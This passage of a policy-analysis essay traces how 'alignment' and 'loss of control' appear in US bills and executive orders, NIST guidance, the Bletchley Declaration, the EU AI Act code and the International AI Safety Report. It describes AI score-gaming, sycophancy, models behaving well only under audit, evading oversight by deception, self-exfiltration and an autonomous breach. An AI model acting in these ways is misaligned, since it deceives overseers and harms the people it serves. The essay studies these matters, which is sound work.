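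Lieu had co-sponsored a 2017 bill that defined AGI and contained questions about jobs and privacy. Moran had attended the June 2025 hearing at which Beall and Clark testified. Over several years, the two legislators thus came to support a measure on loss of control, which they and their supporters described in terms of brakes and switches. An actual incident probably influenced the measure's timing more than any choice of words did.

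Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, described the intent problem as the possibility that AI "will become a 'creature' with its own objectives", which his bill addresses, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. He wants research into keeping AI from becoming self-aware, and says that "virtually no research is being done" on this. Plain language has drawbacks too. An assistant can game its score without being aware of anything, so a programme that looked for self-awareness could miss it. Someone who avoids the word "alignment" may also fail to find the decade of research that uses the term.

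Other recent bills address alignment less directly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on model safety and the workforce. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which could affect statutes like California's, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They later introduced part of it as a separate bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These are assurance measures, and their value for alignment depends on whether the auditors look for hidden objectives or only check paperwork. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt the building of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law.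 An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*, quotes a sentence from their bill that lists threats to working families, to privacy and to "the future of humanity".

### Where the documents fall

The table sorts these documents by whether they use the word "alignment" and whether they mention loss of control. The rows for bills and laws cover only the passages described above, since an incidental phrase such as "aligned with federal standards" elsewhere in a statute would not be relevant. The table omits the Obernolte-Trahan and Sanders bills because press summaries of them are not enough to determine either point.

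| | Loss of control present | Loss of control absent |
|---|---|---|
| **"Alignment" present** | California's Asilomar resolutions, 2018 and 2023 (borderline); Schumer's speech (borderline); Omaar, Haven and Bourgon, 2023; House hearing, 2025 | Horvitz, 2016; Clark, 2018; Fidutam |
| **"Alignment" absent** | Hawley-Blumenthal bill; SB 53; RAISE Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Sherman's bill (borderline) | Brockman, 2016; FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 |

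The borderline entries come close to describing loss of control. The Asilomar group demanded strict control of self-improving systems but did not say what would happen without it. Schumer spoke only of being "unable to manage" the technology. Sherman's creature has its own objectives, but no one says that it cannot be stopped. A stricter reader would move all of them to the right, which would make Schumer's speech the most prominent one to use the term without describing loss of control.

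Most of these documents were included because they bear on alignment or loss of control, so the number in each cell does not show how common each kind is. The difference between the rows is more informative. The upper row consists of speeches, testimony and a non-binding resolution, while the lower row contains every measure in the table that would place a duty on a developer. Legislators used "alignment" to describe what they hoped AI would be like. When they wrote rules about machines that might escape human control, they wrote about control, deception and shutdown, and the broad meaning of "alignment" does not seem to have hindered them.

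## Presidential orders and federal agency documents

The White House addressed alignment in a strategic plan for AI published in October 2016, about seven weeks before the Senate hearing at which Horvitz used the word. The plan came from the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates federal research. A passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" deals with systems that might improve themselves by rewriting their own software. It calls for research on designs that check whether a system still follows its designers' original goals, on ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, and on "value learning", in which a system works out what its users value or intend. It also calls for values that a system cannot remove when it modifies itself.

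The passage closely resembles MIRI's writing. Its heading mentions values, but they are the values of designers and users, so the passage is about alignment in the intent sense. It also includes some control, in the form of confinement. The passage is one paragraph in a plan that sets priorities without assigning money.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which included Horvitz, tied alignment to a national standard. Its 2020 guidance on responsible AI opens with the heading "Aligning Systems and Uses with American Values and the Rule of Law", and covers privacy, fairness, human rights and the law of armed conflict. This is alignment in the values sense, because the heading includes uses, so an official who uses a perfectly obedient system against the wrong people also falls short of the standard. But the commission also advised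 engineers to represent values in a system's goals and utility functions (the formulas it tries to maximise), which raises the intent problem. A benefits office that wrote fairness into its assistant's score would still have to find out whether the assistant was pursuing fairness or only a high score.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and assigns tasks to most of the federal government. It uses a form of "align" three times, always as a verb.

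Two of the uses are administrative. The Department of Transportation's advisers should support pilot projects "as they align with policy priorities" of the department, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, should ensure that contracts for AI "align with the guidance" it issues. Only the use in the passage on schools has an AI system as its subject. That passage requires the Department of Education to write a toolkit that covers designing AI systems to "align with privacy-related laws and regulations". This use is the closest to the values sense because privacy law expresses a society's values, but it is classified as "ambiguous" because the drafters may have meant ordinary legal compliance.

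A search of Biden's executive order for "alignment" would suggest that his officials had ignored the problem. A sentence in the preamble also supports that impression. Biden wrote that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, and the data it is built on. If that were always true, no system could pursue something its builders did not intend.

Executive Order 14110 applies its strictest rules to a "dual-use foundation model", which is a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyber attacks; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight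 through means of deception or obfuscation".

The wording does not specify who evades human control. It could be a model that hides its conduct from its supervisors, or a human fraudster who uses a model to hide from the police. The sentence after the examples slightly favours the second reading, since it concerns safeguards that stop *users* from exploiting a model's unsafe capabilities. Still, "evasion of human control" is hard to read as referring only to fraudsters, so the passage meets the test for addressing loss of control.

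The provision defines the models it covers by capability, regardless of motive. It covers a model that could deceive its overseers even if it never would, but excludes a small model that games its score clumsily. Like California's later SB 53, it is therefore a control provision, which lets drafters avoid deciding what it means for a machine to want something.

The order also told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models that met this definition, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, say how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and hand over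 the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

For the period before official testing guidance existed, the order listed what red-teaming results had to include: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The list omits deceiving overseers, although the definition includes it. Companies had to report the tests they had run on these subjects but did not have to run any, so a developer that had never looked for deception would have had nothing to report about it. The order's general definition of red-teaming does include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which could cover deception but does not require a test for it.

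Another part of the order, on public benefits, shows how far rules concerned only with fairness can go in dealing with a misaligned system. The health department had to publish a plan for automated systems in benefits programmes, including regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. Neither would catch the assistant that exhausts applicants until they withdraw. But the plan also had to cover whether qualified people were actually getting their benefits, and the agriculture department had to tell states to use systems that "maximize program access for eligible recipients". Measuring access would reveal the missing applicants, so these rules would expose the failure in the benefits office even if their drafters had never heard of gaming a score. They would work less well against a later system that behaved properly whenever it predicted an audit.

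President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The reporting duty on dual-use models went with it.

### NIST's profile, from draft to final text

Order 14110 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, 270 days to write a companion on generative AI to its existing guide to AI risk. NIST released a draft of this Generative AI Profile for comment in April 2024, listing twelve risks. The profile is voluntary, but companies and agencies use NIST's documents as checklists, so a listed risk gets much more attention than one mentioned only elsewhere in the text.

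The draft of NIST AI 600-1 mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" in its description of a risk called "Human-AI Configuration", which was mainly about people trusting a machine too much or too little, or becoming attached to it. In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1* (2024), MIRI asked NIST to remove the phrase from that description and give misalignment its own category.

MIRI's main reason was that the two problems need different tests and remedies. Over-reliance and emotional entanglement require a human user, and they occur even with a system that has no goals. A system that seeks power or conceals what it is doing can be dangerous even when nobody is talking to it. Training staff to be suspicious of chatbots helps with the first problem but hardly helps with the second. MIRI conceded that systems of the time lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment a serious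 risk. It offered sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects they want to hear, as a present-day example.

The measures MIRI proposed show the purpose of the separate category. Evaluators would check whether a system can evade or manipulate the evaluation itself. Red teams would sometimes assume that the system is working against the safety measures. Nobody should assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure. Developers of the most capable systems would have to provide assurance, meaning a positive case, with evidence, that the system is safe. Commenting on a draft item about deactivating systems, MIRI also warned that there may be strong economic or social pressure to leave a dangerous system running.

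MIRI proposed that NIST's glossary define misalignment, more broadly than one would expect, as a case in which a system's "objectives, actions, or behaviors" do not align with "human values, intentions, or expectations". This covers the intent and values senses, and arguably the performance sense, since a system that misreads a payslip fails to meet someone's expectations. Elsewhere in the same comment, MIRI uses a much narrower sense, describing systems that act as if their goals differ from those their developers intended and excluding failures caused by a lack of ability. If NIST had adopted the glossary entry without that explanation, it would have put a broad definition into federal guidance at the request of the organisation with the best claim to the narrow one. Specialists themselves sometimes contributed to the term's vagueness in policy.

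NIST published the final profile on 26 July 2024. It still lists twelve risks, and misalignment is not one of them. The definition of Human-AI Configuration now covers people who inappropriately treat a system as human, or who experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement. NIST removed the definition's phrase about misalignment and mis-specified goals.

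The profile gives no reason for the deletion. Its general scope statement limits it to risks that already have an empirical evidence base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That could explain why NIST did not add MIRI's category, but the profile does not connect the two, and the scope statement is a poor explanation for leaving out sycophancy, since MIRI could already cite research on it. What remains of Human-AI Configuration also matches, almost item by item, the list MIRI had suggested for that category once misalignment moved out. NIST therefore removed misalignment from Human-AI Configuration without adding the separate category MIRI had proposed for it. The documents don't show whether anyone at NIST saw the change that way.

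The episode offers some unexpected support for the broad meaning of alignment. The draft classed misalignment among problems of human interaction, the kind of blurring that critics complain about, but it at least included the word, so a company's risk officer could ask about it. The word was dropped altogether when the category was tidied up.

### Ideology and federal contracts

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its stated policy, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The opening section calls for AI systems free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas. The order also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

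On 23 July 2025, the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" turned the complaint about ideology into purchasing rules. Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for its model's removal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science initiative lists the order among the year's main AI measures.

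Much of this is alignment under another name. Truth-seeking mostly fits the performance sense, and neutrality fits the values sense because it is a standard of political value. The exception for judgments that a user has asked for also answers an old question in alignment research: whose intentions count when the people involved disagree? The order gives priority to the user's intentions over the developer's. A model that quietly slants its answers because its developer told it to is aligned with the developer but misaligned with the user.

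One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order attributes this to a developer that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google, whose Gemini model had produced such pictures in 2024, said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not intended it to do so where that made no sense. If so, the order's example of wrong values was at least partly a case of a model applying its training more broadly than its developer wanted. The order's ban on *intentional* encoding of ideology would not have prevented that.

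The idea of buying AI based on its values predates Trump's second term. Biden's order had already told OMB to recommend safeguards against discriminatory and misleading outputs, to apply its risk rules to the AI that agencies buy, and to have someone independent check vendors' claims. As a large customer, the government can set conditions in its contracts without waiting for Congress. Both administrations used that power, but they disagreed about which values to require. In 2025, however, values in the model became the whole subject of a presidential order, and the compulsory reports on models that might evade control had disappeared.

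Vendors can meet the neutrality rule largely by disclosure, for example by showing an agency the standing instructions they give the model and the results of their evaluations. Disclosure is a reasonable way to detect a political slant that a developer wrote down, but it would not detect an aim that the developer does not know about.

### Control in the AI Action Plan

The administration published America's AI Action Plan on the same day as the order on "woke" AI. The White House counts nearly a hundred federal actions in it. The plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Clark had described DeepSeek's own testing to the House in nearly the same terms a month earlier. "Alignment" still refers to values in this passage, but it is an undesirable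 property that an American agency tests for in foreign products.

America's AI Action Plan takes up the alignment researchers' problem under a different heading, which promises investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability means finding out what goes on inside a model, and robustness means that it keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range technology projects.

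This is close to what Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 about understanding a system before trusting it. A DARPA programme that found a way to read a model's aims from its internal numbers would help their project more than speeches about values would. But the plan justifies the research by the needs of military users and describes no scenario in which a system resists its operators, so on a strict reading it is relevant to loss of control but does not address it. Whether the research helps with misalignment depends on what DARPA funds, since a programme could spend its whole budget on making target recognition harder to fool and still fit the plan's heading.

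By the summer of 2025, the administration treated values in models as a matter for procurement officers and placed the research closest to misalignment under "control", which is roughly the division one might suspect. The broad use of "alignment" cannot have caused this division, since the order and the plan made it almost without using the word.

### Security in June 2026

Trump signed the next major order, Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains no form of the word "align" and also drops any mention of keeping AI systems under human control. Its subject is cybersecurity, and it most resembles Biden's order where it defines which models deserve special attention.

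| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Dual-use foundation models" | "Covered frontier models" |
| Dangerous capabilities | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and evasion of human control, as examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Who sets the threshold | The Commerce Department, with a limit on computing power until it did so | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests |
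| What developers do | Report on training, security and red-team results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Force | Compulsory | Voluntary, with an explicit statement that nothing authorises compulsory licensing |

Of the three examples in the 2023 definition, only cyber attacks remain. A model that was expert at deceiving its overseers but poor at hacking would not qualify. The narrower test can be defended on practical grounds, because the National Security Agency knows how to measure hacking ability and the models of 2026 have a great deal of it. Evading a developer's monitoring might also require considerable skill with computers, so a cyber threshold may cover some of the models capable of it. But it would cover them because of their hacking ability, and the officials given early access would be looking for security holes in hospital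 networks and local utilities rather than for a hidden objective in the model.

The order's section on crime has the same slant, treating AI as a tool for a person's criminal purpose. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer, including people who use AI agents to do so.

Within weeks, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that does not fit this picture well. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company now faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence. Whether the breach counts as misuse or misalignment affects who is liable. A prosecutor relying on the June order would have to find somebody who used AI to break in, which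 would be difficult if nobody told the system to do it.

Meanwhile, companies were keeping the categories separate in documents for investors. Duball quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". The warning distinguishes failures caused by a system's incompetence from those caused by misalignment or by outside attacks, but federal policy that year had a developed response only to attacks.

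### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) grouped it with the president's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake.

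*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that an executive order now requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. Under the order, the new term covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The directives the firm describes concern vocabulary, not what a system is aligned with or whether people can restrain it.

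In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human beings in virtually every field. In federal correspondence, the term now officially includes software that sorts letters and even a benefits-office assistant that misreads payslips. "Superintelligence" acquired this broad official meaning in one afternoon, when the president signed a numbered order, whereas "alignment" broadened over a decade, with no identifiable date, as researchers, companies and politicians each used it a little differently.

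After two months of use, it is too early to tell whether the executive branch's broad use of "superintelligence" will help or hurt debate about loss of control. It could cause confusion. MIRI's 2014 agenda has "Aligning Superintelligence" in its title, and a federal employee who saw that phrase today might think it was a guide to ordinary software. If a senator proposed to ban superintelligence until scientists can make it safe, the ban would cover spam filters under the executive branch's definition. But officials who write the word every day may become curious about what it used to mean, and the older term "artificial intelligence" also did little to distinguish a spam filter from a system that might escape its developers.

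The legal definition matters more. The current wording assumes that people define a system's objectives. It covers the assistant that wears applicants down, because that assistant's objective is a score set by a contractor. But it doesn't distinguish between the objective people wrote and the one the system came to pursue, a distinction central to alignment research. The new order could lead to a change in this wording, because it instructs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a statutory definition of SI. Stanciuc reported that Kratsios had 60 days, or until about 28 November, to do so. Congress would then have to enact the definition.

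Kratsios indicated some of his priorities in a speech to the UN Security Council six days before the order. According to Wiley, he talked about growth, science and competitiveness, opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement against harmful uses. The firm expects these points to shape the definition. It also warns that federal language may diverge from that of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Biden's order had tried to prevent such divergence by sending American officials to negotiate common "AI nomenclature and terminology" with allies. NIST, which had the main role in that work, has announced that it is updating its communications to include the new term.

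### The accord of 29 September

The companies' accord of the same day brought "alignment" back. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball calls a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan in four points that rests on internal controls and independent audits. The companies undertake to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model. They also promise to give their oversight staff enough power to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems" in ways nobody intended. (Duball prints "intended ways", presumably a slip.)

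The accord does not appear to define alignment, but the measures around it suggest the intent sense. The sentence about hacking concerns break-ins by the model itself, and the standard is what people intended. Keeping a model out of other people's computers is not a way to monitor for compliance with privacy law or for political neutrality. The intent sense is close to the meaning in the 2016 research plan, although over the following decade federal documents used the word for national values, contract terms and Communist doctrine. The Hugging Face breach is the most likely cause of this return, and Duball says it set off the new push for safety.

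The accord is a borderline case of addressing loss of control. Having staff who can stop a model from hacking is a form of control, but the reported wording doesn't mention a model that people can't stop. Trump himself returned to misuse. He expected frontier models to be "used for the good", and told reporters that when they are not, "I believe we are going to nab them", presumably meaning criminals.

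He also called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' race. The accord does create some pressure without legal force. It provides for outside evaluation and for an independent committee of each company's board to review reports on the controls. Directors who have read that a model failed an alignment check cannot easily claim later that they didn't know.

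How effective that pressure is depends on the audits, and Duball describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad. Unless the companies and their auditors agree on what to look for when they monitor alignment, an auditor could meet such a requirement by checking only that the form was complete.

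## Britain, the European Union, China and international declarations

In September 2021, when few politicians anywhere used the word "alignment", the British government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. The promise appears in a short passage on long-term safety near the end of the *National AI Strategy* (UK Government, 2021).

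The passage does not define "non-aligned" or name the standard that such a system would fail to match. The intent sense fits best. The word describes a system, which rules out the administrative sense, and people who worry about AGI are not usually worried about routine errors such as misreading payslips. A few lines later, the text distinguishes "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", so the danger did not depend on misuse. OpenAI did not make InstructGPT its default model until four months after publication, so an official who knew the word in 2021 had probably learned it from people worried about future systems. Still, "non-aligned" could also cover an AGI that served its developer faithfully but disregarded everyone else's values.

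The American research plan of 2016 used the intent sense earlier, but it set research priorities. Ministers presented the British strategy to Parliament as government policy for the next ten years.

The same document already used the word in other senses. The Ministry of Defence was working on "clear alignment with the values and norms of the society we represent", the values sense, and a new research programme would "align funding programmes", the administrative sense. So in Britain the broad use appeared alongside the narrow one rather than replacing it later.

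Most of the strategy's commitments on long-term risk were to gather information. The Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of the risks and check whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also work with defence, the security services and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent "catastrophic risks". The passage raises misalignment but does not describe people losing the ability to correct or shut down a system, so on a strict reading it does not address loss of control.

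### Fourteen words from Bletchley

Two years later Britain invited other governments to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed the risks for discussion as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". At the summit, 28 countries and the EU endorsed gentler wording. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warn of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

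"Loss of control" had become "issues of control". Perhaps the United States, China and Saudi Arabia would not all have agreed to anything blunter, but the published text does not show who asked for which wording.

The phrase divides risks by whether anyone means to do harm, and it puts alignment on the unintended side. It defines alignment by human intent, so it uses the intent sense more plainly than the 2021 strategy does. It leaves vague how control and alignment are connected ("relating to") and whose intent counts ("human"). The contractor, the caseworker and the applicant in a benefits office are all human, but they want different things from the assistant.

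Later in the declaration, the governments encourage developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control", this time without mentioning alignment. The closing agenda of building shared scientific understanding and risk-based national policies mentions neither alignment nor control. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover. That seems about right. Whether the declaration addresses loss of control is borderline, because it names control as a problem but never describes what losing it would involve.

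### The same words in the AI Act

EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the summit. Recital 110 of the final law (full text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*) contains the fourteen-word Bletchley phrase unchanged, but the sentence around it is different.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shared words | "Substantial risks may arise from" | "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to risks from |
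| After the shared words | An explanation that nobody fully understands the most advanced capabilities, so they are hard to predict | A list of further risks, including weapons, cyber attacks, self-replicating models, bias and disinformation |
| Whose statement it is | 28 countries and the EU, in their own name | EU legislators, reporting what others have identified |
| Legal force | None; it is a political statement | None of its own, but it helps courts interpret the Act |

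The governments at Bletchley asserted the risk directly, whereas EU legislators attribute it in the recital to "international approaches", a slightly odd description of a text the EU had endorsed. The legislators do say directly that general-purpose models could pose systemic risks, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

An EU regulation opens with recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, followed by numbered articles, which create rights and duties. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals have no binding force of their own and cannot override an article, although judges use them to interpret unclear articles. Recital 110 therefore does not oblige companies to align anything with human intent, and a regulator could not fine anyone for breaching it.

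Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk by the model's high-impact capabilities and its effects on the market, health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition mentions neither control nor alignment. If a company argued that a model escaping its supervisors' control was not a systemic risk, a regulator could cite Recital 110, which refers to alignment with human intent. The company could still dispute what such alignment requires, and some critics say the Act's wording gives auditors no guidance on this.

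### Two press reports

Journalists covering the summit had to put the phrase into their own words. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* describes risks from "unintended issues of control as a result of systems' alignment with human intent". Taken literally, this means that systems get out of control *because* they are aligned. That reading barely makes sense, since a system that does exactly what a criminal wants is beyond everyone else's control, but the declaration classes that as misuse. The reporter probably expanded the declaration's "relating to" in a hurry. The same article accurately quotes the sentences that follow.

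In *What is the Bletchley Declaration from UK's Global AI Safety Summit*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, Das (2023) wrote that the declaration emphasises "the necessity of aligning AI systems with human intent". The article's summary presents this as a way to regulate AI, alongside protecting human rights. But the declaration mentions alignment in a warning about a source of risk and does not set it as a goal. Rewriting the warning as a goal makes alignment look like another desirable quality for AI, alongside fairness and transparency.

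Specialists shifted the meaning too. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* quotes Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI, who warned of AIs that "don't do what we want them to do" and in the next sentence recommended aligning them "with human values".

The press reports show that a professional writer could misread the phrase even with the declaration at hand. They cannot show what the negotiators understood, or that most readers misread the phrase, since two articles that stand out for departing from the text are not a representative sample of the coverage. Firstpost's error is more relevant to the charge of diversion, because its article kept the word "alignment" but left out the danger. Computer Weekly reversed the causation but still told its readers that people might have trouble controlling AI.

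### Loss of control in the EU code

The phrase gained practical content in July 2025, when the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It replaces the vague "relating to" with a causal link, listing "misalignment with human intent or values" as one possible cause of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The chapter cites Recital 110 as one basis for its list of risks, so the idea can be traced directly to Bletchley.

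A separate list of model tendencies that might create systemic risk includes misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values (for example, disregard for fundamental rights) and poor reliability. These three match the intent, values and performance senses of alignment, which few other policy texts distinguish. An early draft of the code also used the administrative sense, in a principle that the code's measures should be in line with the Act and with international approaches.

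A company that signs the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers information, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it has set and justified in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the model. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market.

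The chapter also addresses models that behave well only under inspection. It lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among a model's relevant capabilities, and it mentions measuring or reducing a model's ability to evade oversight as one way to make test results credible. It classes a model that copies itself out of secure storage as an "insider threat", the same category as a disgruntled employee. An evaluator following this advice would have some chance of catching the benefits assistant that predicts which files the auditors will open. The assistant itself would fall outside the chapter, which covers providers of models and not the systems others build on them, but the underlying model might qualify.

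The code is voluntary, companies may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could test similar models, get similar results and reach different decisions. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

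Even so, this is much more specific than those fourteen vague words. Within two years of Bletchley, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a procedure that requires them to consider whether people could lose the ability to shut down their models.

### The International AI Safety Report's definition

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines alignment as a model or system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". According to the report, the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

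The definition applies alignment to a propensity, meaning a tendency to act in some way rather than the ability to do so. This excludes the performance sense of alignment, so an assistant that cannot read a payslip lacks a capability but is not misaligned for that reason. The word "propensity" also avoids Christiano's difficulty about what it means for a machine to "try", since researchers can study a tendency through behaviour. The definition is as broad as it could be about the standard for alignment, so the assistant that a minister orders to make claims difficult could count as either aligned or misaligned under the glossary.

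When the writers explain how misalignment arises, they use a narrower standard, under which a model is misaligned if it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. One cause is a training goal that only approximates the intended one. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers, and the systems became better at convincing people that the answers were correct without getting more of them right. The other is that the model learns the wrong lesson from training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual spot. Its training score could not have revealed the mistake, because fetching the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward.

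Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as one route to loss of control. Another is that somebody deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control, and that system may be perfectly aligned with that person. In either case, a disaster would also require that the system be capable enough and be deployed with access to something important. They reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside *anyone's* control with no clear way to regain it, a higher threshold than the EU code's, which covers any model that people can no longer reliably direct.

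Despite using a broad definition, this series of reports has remained specific about catastrophe. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped those topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it includes a separate section on loss of control.

It is harder to say whether governments share the definition. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise on the report, but these experts gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent their governments' views. Some of the same people also worked on both the report and the EU code. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the code, and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, was a special adviser on the report. Where the code and the report agree about misalignment,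 the main reason may be that governments asked the same specialists to write both.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain has funded alignment research under that name. On 30 July 2025 the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until that February, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The UK Government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI added £5.6 million the following February, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million for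 some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

The people announcing the project used "alignment" in several ways. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said alignment means getting systems to "behave as we want them to" and therefore to serve "our best interests" at all times. The two can differ, since people often want things that are bad for them. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a charity that helped fund the project, spoke of human values. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came closest to the original worry when he warned, "Misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The press release also presents alignment as good for business, on the grounds that distrust holds back the adoption of AI.

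The rules for applicants were much narrower than the publicity, and would exclude, for example, a study of whether a chatbot reflects British values. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project had to address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

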